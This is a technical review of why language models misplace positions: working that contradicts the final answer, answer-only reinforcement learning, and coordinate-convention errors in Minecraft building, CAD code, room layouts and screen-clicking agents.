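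On one of the multiple-choice tests, turning reasoning on reduced the number of answers that became wrong from 179 to 67. It mainly prevented failures in which the working also went wrong, which fell from about 156 to 33. Contradictions, in which the working was still correct, rose from about 23 to 34. They made up a larger share of the remaining failures mainly because the other failures had become rarer.

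Another run of Qwen3-32B, which read the working without seeing the question, judged the working to be correct. As a check, GPT-4o read 100 of the contradictory cases. It found the same conclusion as Qwen3-32B in 86, no clear conclusion in 13 and a different one in 1. It always found a conclusion in the cases where the working and the answer were both correct, so some of the contradictions may come from working that didn't reach a clear conclusion.

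#### The probability of the correct letter

Li and colleagues then measured the probability of each answer letter at the point just after the working. In 84% of the contradictory cases, the correct letter was still the most probable. Its average probability was 82%.

They conclude that something overrides the correct letter between this point and the answer. But a language model draws each token from its probabilities at that moment, so there is no later stage where an override could happen. One explanation for the wrong answers is chance. If the correct letter has a probability of 82%, the model will write a different letter 18% of the time, and a study that selects the wrong answers will include these cases.

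Another explanation is that the words the model wrote before the letter changed the probabilities. Li and colleagues tried four openings for the answer, including one the model had generated naturally, and the correct letter was the most probable in 84% to 91% of cases, which makes this explanation less likely. They also found that the errors were concentrated in turns where the user had suggested a wrong letter. The suggestion may have raised the probability of that letter enough for the model to pick it occasionally.

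Asking the model to rewrite its answer to match the conclusion of its working made its answers less accurate. On the two multiple-choice tests, this turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 56% and 35% of the cases where it was used, and corrected a wrong answer in only 13% and 19%. Li and colleagues attribute this to the working, which by then contained both the user's suggested option and the correct one.

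#### Numbers instead of letters

Contradictions were rarer with numerical answers. On school mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B changed a correct answer to a wrong one on only 4% of questions. In 8 of 25 such cases, the working still reached the correct number. Li and colleagues suggest that a numerical answer is usually the last step of the calculation, so it is less likely to differ from the working, whereas a multiple-choice answer needs an extra step to match the result to a letter.

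A coordinate can fall into either category. If the task uses the same axes as the working, the model only has to repeat (6, 10). If the task requires latitude first, or positions on a scale from 0 to 1000, the model has to convert its result after the working. Contradictions should therefore be more common when the required coordinate convention differs from the one in the working. When a model names the right target but clicks in the wrong place, the click also involves an extra step like this.

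#### Counts that don't reach the output

A model can also lose a correct value even when it writes no working. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, asked models to count long rows of identical items. In six open-weight models, Dai and Fan could read the exact count from activations in the early layers 69% to 96% of the time. By the last layer, accuracy had dropped by 20 to 50 percentage points.

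They also cite two other 2026 studies, by Venkatesh and by Datta and colleagues, that found that late layers overwrite or suppress counts that earlier layers represent. But when Dai and Fan shifted the last token's activations along the direction they had used to read the count, the answer almost never changed. As with the probes for position and sign, the count they could read may not have been the one the model used.

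Dai and Fan also tested whether errors arise when the model writes out the number. Gemini 3.7 Flash's count was exactly 100 too low in 32 of 47 errors when it answered in ordinary digits, 31 of 62 when it answered in words, and 42 of 58 when it put spaces between the digits. Because this error was common in all three formats, the model was probably not dropping the hundred while writing the answer, though it may have dropped it in its earlier reasoning.

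The same method could help explain lost minus signs. If a model drops the sign when writing "−5" but writes "minus five" correctly, the error arises when it writes the number rather than when it calculates it.

### Training that rewards only the answer

Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many responses and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes a group of responses to each question. If response i receives reward R<sub>i</sub>, its advantage is

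A<sub>i</sub> = (R<sub>i</sub> − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Every token in the response gets the same advantage. If the reward depends only on the final answer, GRPO can't distinguish good working from bad. Suppose a model gives four responses to the chair problem:

| Result of the working | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 10) | (6, 10) | 1 | +1 |
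| (6, 10) | (6, 4) | 0 | −1 |
| (6, 4) | (6, 10) | 1 | +1 |
| (6, 4) | (6, 4) | 0 | −1 |

The response that calculates (6, 4) but gives the correct answer, (6, 10), gets as much credit as the one that is right throughout. The response that correctly calculates (6, 10) but then answers (6, 4) is penalised for all of its text, including the correct working.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, measured the effect on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and video. They gave GPT-4o-mini the working and final answer from each response and asked whether the two were consistent. The consistency rate is the share it judged consistent. The last row of the table shows results for ACRE, a training method they propose.

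| Training | MathVista (mathematics with images) | MMVU (questions about videos) |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 85.2% | 82.3% |
| Worked examples, then GRPO | 81.3% | 79.7% |
| Worked examples, then ACRE | 87.5% | 82.8% |

The model contradicted its written working in 15% to 18% of responses before reinforcement learning, and GRPO raised that rate by only 3 or 4 percentage points. Human experts who judged 50 responses from each test also found that answers became less consistent with the working, but the difference was only three responses on one test and two on the other.

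The rewards also don't explain the most common type of contradiction well. In Video-R1-7B, another model trained with a version of GRPO, Huang and colleagues found correct working followed by a wrong answer in 18.4% of responses on MMVU, and wrong working followed by a correct answer in 2.5%. An answer-only reward penalises the first pattern and encourages the second. Huang and colleagues suggest that penalising sound working pushes the model away from careful step-by-step reasoning, which could indirectly weaken the connection between its working and its answers.

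#### Rewards for agreement

ACRE adds a second test during training. The model writes its working and chooses an option. ACRE then reorders the options, and the model has to choose again using the same working. It gets the largest reward only if both choices are correct.

This test also shows how much models copy. After training on worked examples alone, the model chose the same option after the shuffle for only 31% of MMVU questions. Huang and colleagues attribute this to working that ends with a phrase like "the answer is (C)". The shuffle makes C a different option, so a model that copies the letter changes its answer. GRPO raised the figure to 50%, and ACRE raised it to 75%. GRPO therefore made the model's choices more stable in this test, although it also made them agree with the working less often.

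On average, ACRE was about 2 percentage points more accurate than GRPO on video questions and 1.5 points on mathematics. Coordinate questions have no answer options to shuffle, but training could use a similar reward by keeping the working fixed and asking the model for the result in another coordinate convention. A model that used its working would answer (6, 10) when y points up and convert that answer correctly when y points down.

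Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRubric*, reward the steps directly. Their method collects several of the model's own responses that reached the correct answer, and another language model lists the steps they have in common. These steps become a checklist for that problem. The reward is then

r = λ r<sub>answer</sub> + (1 − λ) r<sub>checklist</sub>,

where r<sub>checklist</sub> is the share of listed steps that a response contains, and λ sets how much the final answer counts.

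In one of their examples, the model must work out how many rhombuses make up a folding door 8.0 units wide, where each rhombus contributes 0.4 units. The answer is 8.0 / 0.4 = 20. In one response, the model calculated 20, needlessly halved it to 10, added 1 to get 11, and then stated without explanation that the correct number should be 20. A reward based only on the final answer gives this response full credit.

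Jia and colleagues also report a strict accuracy, which counts a correct answer only if it is consistent with the working. Their results give mixed support to their claim that contradictions are particularly common after intensive reinforcement learning. Strict scoring lowered the average for the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 3.8 points, from 49.0% to 45.2%, but by only 2.7 points for MM-Eureka, a model trained by reinforcement learning. Strict accuracy does not detect correct working followed by a wrong answer, because the consistency check applies only to correct answers.

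### Formats that put the answer first

Software often asks a model to reply in named fields, such as "position" and "reasoning", which the model writes in order. If "position" comes first, the model has to give a coordinate before it has written any working, and may then work out a different one in the "reasoning" field. The model didn't depart from its working in this case, because it hadn't written any when it gave the coordinate.

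Garcia measured how much accuracy models lose by answering early, but did not test the order of fields. Qwen2.5-3B wrote solutions to 200 mathematics problems, and Garcia interrupted it after each step to ask for the final answer. The model was right 1.5% of the time before any steps, 2% after one, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% after the full solution. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.5% and reached 49%.

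The loss should be smaller for a single conversion, which takes fewer steps than a typical mathematics problem. But it can still be large for spatial tasks, as with Huang's Taiwanese model, which could only guess at headings without its written working.

Many newer models can reason privately before they reply, so an answer in the first field needn't be a guess. The "reasoning" field is then a second account, written after the model has settled on its answer. If the position in that account differs from the answer, the reply will look contradictory even if the answer agrees with the private reasoning.

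### Whether the working produced the answer

Most of these explanations assume that the written working is the calculation the model performed. It may not be, because a model can also use the question directly and reach an answer through steps it never writes down.

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems. A program generated the problems, so it could also check every written step. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid working. More than half of these invalid solutions had correct arithmetic but used the wrong quantities.

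Some of that may be harmless, because the checker rejects a step that uses the wrong quantity even if the right one happens to have the same value. The stronger result is that models trained on solutions to other problems still answered about 82% of problems correctly at lengths seen in training, although none of their written working was valid. They did best on short problems. At 15 operations, the longest in training, they got only about 20% right, while always answering zero would score about 15%. So the models could do short calculations without useful working but needed it for long ones.

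Puduppully and colleagues caution that a model may have reasoned usefully internally even when its written working is invalid. Their models had only 124 million parameters, so large language models may behave differently. But a single conversion like the chair problem is short enough that a capable model might do it without relying on its written steps. The answer and the working would then be separate attempts at the same problem, and either could be wrong.

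#### Measuring which steps matter

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of each step by having a model continue from that point 50 times. The effect of step a, coming after text s, is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where V is the chance of reaching the same final answer before the step, and Q is the chance after it.

In one geometry problem, the model checked its working twice, in wording so similar that a reader couldn't have told which check mattered. The first made no difference, but the second exposed a sign error in a point's position and raised the chance of reaching the model's eventual correct answer from about 52% to 94%.

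Du and colleagues also traced how Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters reached wrong answers. With reasoning turned off, only 1% to 3% of wrong responses were likely from the start to end in the wrong answer they gave. With reasoning on, the figure was 12% for the smallest model. A strongly memorised answer should come up again in most fresh attempts, so memorisation probably doesn't explain most of these errors.

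In wrong responses, the step that most often had a large effect was the one that stated the final answer. Du and colleagues suggest that, with reasoning off, the model often made up a wrong answer at the end instead of working towards it. The large effect fits an answer that contradicts the working, but it also fits working that never reached a clear conclusion, because stating one of several answers that are still possible will always have a large effect.

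### Tests that would separate the causes

A researcher who finds a contradiction can keep the response up to the end of the working, then change one thing at a time. The causes predict different results:

| Possible cause | Change | Expected result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised answer | Change the numbers in the question and have the model solve it again | The old answer persists, or the contradiction disappears |
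| Copying | Change only the last position stated in the working | The answer changes to match |
| Competing suggestion | Remove the suggested position from the prompt and keep the working | The contradiction disappears |
| Chance | Generate the answer 50 times from the same working | Only some of the answers contradict it |
| Answer-only training | Give the same questions to the model before and after that training | Contradictions are more common afterwards |
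| Answer-first format | Ask for the working before the answer | The contradiction disappears |

Generating the answer repeatedly is a good first test because it needs no change to the text. If 3 answers out of 50 are (6, 4) and the rest are (6, 10), the original contradiction probably came from random sampling, and always choosing the most probable token should remove it. If all 50 are (6, 4), the cause is systematic and the other tests are worth running.

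The researcher needs to make one more change to find out whether the answer depends on the working at all. Suppose they rewrite the working so that the person faces north, and correct every later step to match. The working now ends at (1, 9), although the person still faces east in the question. If the model answers (1, 9), it is using the working, or at least its last line. If it answers (6, 10), it is getting the position from the question.

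Deleting the line that states (1, 9) but keeping the steps that lead to it would distinguish these two uses of the working. A model that still answers (1, 9) must be using the steps. Garcia recommends first measuring how well the model does from the question alone, because a model that can already solve the problem may ignore changes to the working. The researcher would also need to test many layouts, since a disagreement on one chair could be due to chance.

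## Errors recorded in block building, engineering drawings and room layouts

A wall, a machine part or a furnished room needs many positions that fit together, so small error rates add up, as they do on a long route. If a model places each block correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets a structure of 100 blocks entirely right only about 37% of the time. In practice, models often write a program that places blocks in loops, so one wrong number can misplace a whole row.

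Software can also check the objects these tasks produce, for example whether a wall is the right length, a hole goes through a part, or a table blocks a door. Such a check can show that something is in the wrong place, but not why. The error may come from a misinterpreted instruction, the wrong convention for the software, or a mistake in arithmetic.

### Blocks in Minecraft

In *A LLM Benchmark based on the Minecraft Builder Dialog Agent Task*, an early test of this kind, Madge and Poesio (2024) gave Llama-3-70B instructions based on recorded conversations in which one person told another what to build. The model had to place blocks at stated positions on a grid, place or remove blocks next to an existing one, and build simple shapes such as rows and towers.

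| Task | Score without written working | Score with written working |
|---|---|---|
| Stated position on the grid | 43.0 | 76.5 |
| Next to an existing block | 82.0 | 95.8 |
| Simple shapes | 59.0 | 60.3 |

When the model did not write out its working, it often failed to calculate one of the three coordinates. This may be why writing out the working helped most with grid positions. A block and its immediate neighbour differ in only one coordinate, so the model can copy the other two, but it has to calculate all three for a position on the grid.

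The model also frequently treated south as negative z, although the prompt stated that z increases to the south, as it does in Minecraft. Suppose a blue block is at (4, 1, 7) and the instruction is to place a green block two blocks south of it. The green block belongs at (4, 1, 9), but a model that subtracts puts it at (4, 1, 5), four blocks too far north. If the next instruction is to put a red block on top of the green one, the red block goes to (4, 2, 5), which is correct relative to the green block but also four blocks too far north.

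In this example the model measures from the right object and subtracts correctly, so its mistake is about the convention. Madge and Poesio found that a worked example in the prompt could prevent the error. They don't report how often it happened, but it can't have been every time. If their test covered the six immediate neighbours of a block, a model that always reversed north and south would score at most 67, and Llama scored 82.

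### Whole structures

*MineCEraft* (Lee, Sidhu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 723 building tasks, such as the frame of a two-storey building in which each floor is 4 blocks above the one below. The model wrote a plan and then code that placed the blocks in the game. A program checked the result, and a task counted as solved only if the structure passed every applicable check.

The table gives the percentage of tasks that passed. Each check applied to only some of the tasks, so a model's overall score can be higher than its score for shape.

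| Model | All checks | Material | Size | Shape | No floating blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 39.6 | 90.1 | 77.0 | 37.8 | 67.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.3 | 65.1 | 52.8 | 31.6 | 91.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.6 | 69.0 | 39.3 | 20.4 | 53.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.4 | 28.4 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 51.5 |

Two construction engineers solved about 90% of a sample of 25 tasks. The models date from 2025, so the newest ones may do better.

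Gemini 3 Pro followed every route correctly in Sidhu and Hockenmaier's grid tests, so most of its failures here probably don't come from converting single directions. In a building task, the model must also choose many of the measurements and make the pieces fit together. Arithmetic doesn't seem to be the main problem either. Asked to build the largest possible one-room cabin from 56 planks, models often found the best answer, a hollow cube with 4³ − 2³ = 56 blocks, but neither engineer did.

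The checks don't show how many of the failures were sign errors or axis swaps. The size check treats the two horizontal axes as interchangeable, so a house that should be 5 by 8 passes if the model builds it 8 by 5. A mirror image also passes. The size check does detect counting errors. For example, a wall of 10 blocks that starts at x = 3 should end at x = 12, so a model that adds 10 to 3 and ends the wall at 13 has built 11 blocks.

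To pass the check for floating blocks, every block must connect to the ground through other blocks. A building that starts one block too high fails even if all its horizontal positions are right. (One remedy is to remove the vertical coordinate from the model's task.)

Lee and colleagues also report that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt did not improve how efficiently the models moved from block to block while laying a foundation. This seems to conflict with the 2024 results, but the test did not measure whether the blocks were in the right places. The standard prompt also told the models to be very brief. When Lee and colleagues removed that instruction, some scores rose and others fell.

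### A hole that misses the part

Some computer-aided design (CAD) software lets engineers describe a part as a program. In CadQuery, a Python library, the program draws a flat outline on a "workplane" and then extrudes it (extends it into a solid). To make a hole, the program extrudes a circle into a cylinder and subtracts the cylinder from the part.

Dong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *ASSEMCAD*, list five typical failures from their work on getting language models to design assemblies of parts. One of them involves the workplane called "XZ". Every workplane has its own x and y axes, which lie in the plane, and a normal, which is the direction of a positive extrusion. The normal is the cross product of local x and local y, in that order:

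| Workplane | Local x | Local y | Direction of a positive extrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "XY" | +X | +Y | +Z |
| "YZ" | +Y | +Z | +X |
| "XZ" | +X | +Z | −Y |

For "XZ", the calculation is (1, 0, 0) × (0, 0, 1) = (0, −1, 0), so a positive distance runs towards negative Y, although on the other two workplanes it runs in the positive direction. A positive offset also moves the workplane itself towards negative Y.

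Suppose an arm fills the space from y = 0 to y = 10 mm and needs a hole for an axle 8 mm wide. The model draws a circle with a radius of 4 mm on the "XZ" workplane at y = 0 and extrudes it by 10 mm. The cylinder runs from y = 0 to y = −10, so it touches the surface of the arm but doesn't enter it. Subtracting the cylinder removes nothing, and the program finishes without an error. When the model adds the axle, it passes through solid material, and the two parts overlap by

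πr²L = π × 4² × 10 ≈ 503 mm³.

Extruding by −10 mm would have made the hole. If the arm had been centred on the workplane, from y = −5 to y = 5, the original program would have drilled halfway through it. As with south in Minecraft, the model can interpret the instruction correctly and calculate the right distance but still get the sign wrong because of the axis convention.

The system that Dong and colleagues built catches this error by testing points in the finished part. Points along the axis of the hole should be empty, with material around them. If the test fails, the system sends an error message so the model can repair the program.

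Their list also includes a similar problem with slanted faces. The software automatically sets the directions of the local axes on such a face, so an offset can move a part in an unexpected direction. They solve this by making the program specify the direction.

Joining two ordinary faces also reverses a direction. The system rotates the second part 180° about its local x axis so that the faces meet, and a point at (x, y, z) on that part ends up at (x, −y, −z) relative to the first. A peg 3 mm above the centre of one face therefore fits a hole 3 mm below the centre of the other. The system calculates this itself, but a model that writes out all the positions has to allow for the reversal.

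The list describes failures without counting them, so it doesn't show how common the "XZ" error is. The study's rates measure other things. For example, on 120 assemblies, 85% of the programs by Claude 4.8 ran, but another language model judged that only about 1% preserved the intended assembly structure. The other 99% didn't necessarily have parts in the wrong place.

### Misplaced parts in other CAD studies

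Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High-Fidelity CAD Generation via LLM-Driven Program Generation*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to write CadQuery programs. Only about 1% of its programs failed to produce a valid solid, but a valid solid can still be wrong. The published failures include parts wrongly positioned relative to each other and a shape that contradicts the description. The researchers blame weak spatial reasoning, but they show only one example of each kind of failure. One can't tell from a picture of a misplaced part whether the model misread the description, used the wrong convention or miscalculated.

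Their scores suggest that numbers are harder to get right than operations. On simpler parts, their model and an earlier one, CAD-LLaMA, chose the right operations about equally often, scoring 90.4 and 91.4. But CAD-LLaMA's shapes were much further from the correct ones, with a median distance of 37.5 compared with 14.7. This distance reflects wrong dimensions as well as wrong positions.

The distance is a common measure called Chamfer distance. Software samples points on the surfaces of both shapes and computes

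The Chamfer distance between two sets of points, CD(X, Y), is the mean squared distance from each point in X to the nearest point in Y, plus the mean squared distance from each point in Y to the nearest point in X.

Li and colleagues first centre both shapes and scale them to the same size. A correctly shaped part in the wrong place therefore gets a perfect score, and only errors in the relative positions of its features count.

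Dong and colleagues rejected this measure for assemblies because large parts dominate it. Suppose a housing has 10,000 sample points and a bolt has 100, with the bolt's points typically about 5 mm from the housing. By their approximation, the distance is about 0.32 if the housing is shifted by 0.4 mm but only 0.25 if the bolt is missing, so the assembly without the bolt gets the better score.

In *LLM4CAD-Editor*, Sun and Sha (2026) had Qwen3-32B edit existing designs in CadQuery and in their own language, in which a program can refer to an edge or face by name instead of finding it by its position. After editing, 82.5% of the programs in their language ran, compared with 58.4% of those in CadQuery. These figures don't measure misplacement, and the comparison favours their language because they had trained the model to use it but gave it no extra training in CadQuery.

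Their examples on a simple block say more about causes:

- To select the block's vertical edges in CadQuery, the model defined a box around them but made it smaller than the block. The box contained no edges, and the program failed. This was a mistake in working out sizes.
- To hollow out the block, the model used the right CadQuery command but did not correctly select the top face as the one to open. This was a mistake about how the software works.
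- To add a cone on top, the model had to rotate a triangle around a vertical axis. The instruction didn't say where to put the triangle, and in both languages the cone ended up floating above the block. The model had failed to fill in a position that the instruction left out.

These are single cases, so they don't show which kind of mistake is most common.

### Code for drawings

Code for scientific plots usually measures y up from the bottom, but SVG, a format for web graphics, measures it down from the top. In a drawing 100 units high, a label 80 units above the bottom therefore has y = 80 in such a plot and y = 20 in SVG. A model that confuses the two and writes y = 80 in SVG puts the label near the bottom.

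In *Omni-I2C*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well models could write code to reproduce 1,080 images, including charts, diagrams and molecules. They then manually examined errors made by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL-235B. Layout errors and missing or misread objects together made up more than 60% of the errors. The layout errors included distorted proportions as well as wrong coordinate transformations.

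That figure is a share of the errors, so it doesn't show how many drawings had something in the wrong place. The sample size is also unclear, because the paper gives it as 240 drawings in total but also as 100 for each of the three models.

Since the models started from images, they may have misjudged a position before writing any code. Zhou and colleagues laid a coordinate grid over each image, which should have made positions easier to read, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for exact values in the code fell from 39.9% to 35.9%. They attribute the drop to visual clutter, so the result doesn't rule out misread positions as a cause of the errors.

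### Furniture that blocks the door

In room layouts, a model can convert every relative description correctly and still produce a room that doesn't work. Gumin, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Procedural Scene Programs for Open-Universe Scene Generation*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write programs that placed each object relative to earlier ones. For example, a program might set the right-hand side of a chair 0.1 m to the left of a table. The computer works out the coordinates, so the model has much less arithmetic to do.

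The researchers describe a common mistake in which the model "forgets" an earlier object. It places a door, then a chair to the left of the door, and 20 lines later a table to the right of the chair. Suppose the door runs from x = 3 to 4 m and the chair from 2.3 to 2.8 m. A 1.2 m wide table that starts 0.1 m to the right of the chair then runs from 2.9 to 4.1 m and blocks the door. The chair and table are both on the sides the program specified, and the computer added correctly, but the model didn't take the door into account when it placed the table.

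Before any correction, the layouts had an average of 12.3 errors each. This figure counts overlapping objects, objects outside the room and objects without support, whatever the cause, so it doesn't measure forgetting alone. Many of the scenes were crowded, and a room with 30 objects has 435 pairs that could overlap.

Gumin and colleagues noticed that most of the model's mistakes were wrong numbers or facing directions, though they give no breakdown. They wrote a program that searched for better values for both. With about 7 changes per scene, it removed about 11 errors and left an average of 1.1, so a single wrong value probably often caused several errors.

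A layout can pass all these checks and still not match the instruction. A lamp on the wrong side of a bed doesn't overlap anything, so it doesn't count as an error. The search can't repair swapped x and y coordinates either. Another method moved objects individually and left only 0.5 errors per scene, but it tended to separate chairs from their tables. When GPT-4o compared pictures of the layouts, it chose those with 1.1 errors per scene 61% of the time.

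## Screen and image coordinates in tool use

Some software lets a language model operate a computer or phone through the same screen a person would use. The software sends the model a screenshot, the model replies with an action such as a click at a certain position, and the software carries it out. The user may have asked for "the icon to the right of the search box", but the click has to be made at a specific pixel. Several programs handle the coordinates between the model's reply and the click, so the click can miss even when the model has located the icon correctly.

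### From screenshot to click

A click usually takes five steps:

1. The software captures the screen.
2. If the image is too large for the model, the software or the model's provider shrinks it.
3. The model finds the target in the image and writes its position.
4. The software reads the numbers in the reply and converts them to screen pixels.
5. The operating system moves the pointer there and sends the click to the topmost window.

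Suppose a 2560 × 1440 pixel screen has a target button at (1920, 360), counting from the top left corner. Models read an image in small squares and accept only a limited number of them. *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (Shi, Gan and Jiang, 2026) gives a limit of about 2,500 squares for Qwen3-VL, each 32 pixels wide. The screenshot needs 80 × 45 = 3,600 squares, so it has to shrink to about 2133 × 1200 pixels. In the smaller image, the button is at (1600, 300).

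Qwen3-VL writes normalised coordinates from 0 to 1000, so the shrinking makes no difference to its answer. The button is still three quarters of the way across and a quarter of the way down, which is (750, 250). The software then has to calculate

X = 2560 × 750 / 1000 = 1920 and Y = 1440 × 250 / 1000 = 360.

Software that reads (750, 250) as pixels clicks about 1,175 pixels away from the button, even though the model's answer is correct. A range check won't catch the mistake, because (750, 250) is also a valid pixel. If a model instead answers in pixels of the shrunken image, its answer would be (1600, 300), and software that doesn't multiply by 1.2 misses the button by about 326 pixels.

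Many agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps) can also zoom in by asking for an enlarged crop of the screen. If the crop runs from (1600, 180) to (2240, 540), the button is exactly in the middle of it, at (500, 500) on the normalised scale. This position is an offset from the crop's top left corner, so the full conversion is

X = 1600 + 640 × 0.5 = 1920 and Y = 180 + 360 × 0.5 = 360.

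If the model gives (500, 500) as a position on the whole screen, the click lands in the centre, at (1280, 720).

### Different models, different numbers

In *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested five models from different companies on the same phone tasks in April 2026. Their software had to convert four kinds of coordinates before it could carry out a tap. The last column shows how each model would write the position of the example button.

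| Model | Convention | The button |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Fractions of the screenshot's width and height | 1920/2560, 360/1440 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Decimals from 0 to 1 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0 to 1000 | 750, 250 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 0 to 1000 | 750, 250 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0 to 999 | 749, 250 |

Confusing Gemini's scale with Qwen's moves a click by less than 3 pixels on this screen, which is harmless for most buttons, but reading Kimi's decimals on the scale from 0 to 1000 would send every click to the top left corner.

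Software also can't always ask for x and y separately, because a model writes x first and y can depend on it. In *Small Vision-Language Models Are Fast Self-Checking Pointing Decision Models* (2026), researchers filled in x as 500 for every target and asked only for y. Accuracy fell from 71.9% to 53.2% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and by 3 to 5 percentage points for two smaller ones. A model that gets x wrong may therefore be more likely to get y wrong too.

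### The same nine places in different words

A benchmark that asks for coordinates in an unfamiliar convention can make a model look as if it can't see where things are. In September 2026, Frontera Del Valle measured this effect in *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision–Language Models Is a Readout Limit*. The test divided each of 200 photographs into a grid of nine cells and asked the model which cell contained a named object. The model answered with a number from 1 to 9, and the options for a given photograph always came in the same order. Only the description of the cells changed, between English names such as "middle-right", pixel coordinates, and normalised coordinates from 0 to 999. Both coordinate versions gave the origin and the direction of the axes, and the pixel version also gave the image size.

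The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score 11.1%.

| Model | English names | Pixels | 0 to 999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 68.5 | 20.0 | 59.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.0 | 59.0 | 5.0 |
| InternVL3-2B | 46.0 | 13.5 | 19.0 |

Qwen3-VL-4B scored 48.5 points lower when the options were given in pixels, although the photographs, question and nine places were the same. The model didn't have to write coordinates, so difficulty producing digits can't explain the lower score.

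Which model scored higher also depended on the convention. The two Qwen models were level with English names, but Qwen2.5-VL led by 39 points with pixels and Qwen3-VL led by 54.5 with normalised coordinates. Each led in the convention it was trained on, which Qwen's technical reports give as pixels for the older model and a scale from 0 to 1000 for the newer one. A developer who replaces the older model with the newer one and leaves the conversion code unchanged could therefore get less accurate clicks.

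Qwen2.5-VL's score of 5% is below chance, which suggests that it misread the numbers in a consistent way. Suppose the object is in the middle-right cell of a photograph 640 pixels wide and 426 high, at pixel (533, 213). The correct normalised option is (833, 500). But if the model reads the options as pixels, (500, 167) is much closer to the object, and that option stands for the top-centre cell. Qwen2.5-VL chose the option predicted by this misreading in 53% of cases, against about 12% expected by chance. The software in the click example made the same scaling mistake.

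#### Coordinates with the wrong names

Adding the correct English name to each pixel coordinate raised Qwen3-VL-4B's score from 20% to 39%. To test whether the model used the coordinates or just the names, Frontera Del Valle then attached a wrong name to every coordinate. For example, the option for the centre of the photograph read "(320, 213) [middle-left]".

With pixel coordinates, the model chose the option with the correct coordinate 16% of the time, the one with the correct name 25% of the time, and another option 59% of the time. With normalised coordinates, which it was trained on, it chose the correct coordinate 45% of the time and the correct name only 14%. So it could use normalised coordinates even when the names conflicted with them, but it made little use of pixel coordinates.

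This test doesn't predict how accurate a model will be. The model rarely followed two other conventions, grid references (such as "A1") and percentages, when they conflicted with a wrong name, so Frontera Del Valle expected both to score below 20%. Grid references scored 31% and percentages scored 23%.

Frontera Del Valle concludes that coordinates mainly cause trouble when the model has to produce them, but one of the results behind this is weaker than it looks. When the question gave the coordinate and asked which of six objects was there, Qwen3-VL-4B scored only 3.5 points lower with pixel coordinates. However, it still scored 93.5% when the coordinate in the question had a wrong name attached. The options in the published example include a microwave, a kite, a donut and a baseball glove, so the model may often have picked the one listed object it could see.

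The effect is smaller in stronger models. Gemini got 94.5% right with English names and scored 11 points lower with pixel coordinates, counting only replies the scorer could read, while GPT-4o showed no clear loss. Choosing among nine cells is much coarser than clicking, so these results don't show how far a click would miss.

### A dot in a known place

Developers can identify a model's coordinate convention by showing it an image with a single dot and asking for the dot's position. Shi and colleagues used a dot test like this in their October 2026 study of 12 models, including GPT-6.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4. They examined the frame (the version of the image that the numbers refer to), the scale and the answer format, and they advise developers to check all three for every model and mode.

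The frame of reference can be hard to notice. According to Shi and colleagues, Gemini's interface pads an image to a square before the model processes it. If a model's coordinates referred to the padded square, with the padding at the bottom, the button in the example would be at about (750, 141) instead of (750, 250). Software that applied those coordinates to the original image would click at the correct x position but about 157 pixels too high.

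In an image 1000 pixels wide and 1000 high, pixel coordinates are the same as coordinates normalised to a scale of 0 to 1000. A dot on the diagonal from the top left corner of such an image has equal x and y values, so it can't show whether the model has swapped the axes. Testing images of several sizes, including some that the provider will shrink, helps to show which coordinate system the model is using.

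Newer models place a dot within about 1 pixel of its true position, so they no longer struggle to locate a plain mark. Shi and colleagues list coordinate conventions as "not improving" because they still differ between providers, between modes of the same model, and even between answers.

Their experiments with zooming show how much conversion can matter. They compared agents that chose their own crops with a method where software split the drawing into tiles and converted the model's answers back to the full drawing. The agents based on Gemini 3.8 and Qwen3-VL counted symbols as accurately as the tile method did. But only 64% and 21% of their positions, respectively, were close enough to a symbol, compared with 95% and 70% for the tile method. The models had apparently found the symbols in the crops but failed to convert the positions to coordinates on the full drawing.

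### The right target and a missed click

A model can choose the right button and still give the wrong position for it. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026) calls this a grounding error and separates it from three other failures: misunderstanding the task, misreading the state of the screen, and missing an operation hidden in a menu or shortcut. It counts a failure as a grounding error only when the model's written reasoning names the correct target and the model chooses a suitable action, but the action misses the target.

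Another language model applied these labels to GPT-5.4-mini's work and found grounding errors in 27.5% of tasks on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, and in 70% on WebForge, a set of web tasks. These percentages fit 87 of 316 tasks and 35 of 50, so they seem to be shares of all tasks, not just failed ones. The researchers attribute the higher rate on WebForge to web pages with many small targets.

These rates are much higher than the rate of missed clicks because a single miss puts a task in the category. If a task took 20 clicks and the misses were independent, 27.5% of tasks would have at least one miss at a miss rate of 1.6% per click, and 70% would at a rate of about 6%.

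In one of their examples, the model had to open the slide transition settings in a presentation. It wrote that it was clicking "the Slide Transition icon on the right" but clicked at (1614, 489), when a click at (1888, 438) would have worked. A scaling error in the software would usually have made both numbers too small or both too large. Here x was too small and y too large, so the model probably misjudged the icon's position.

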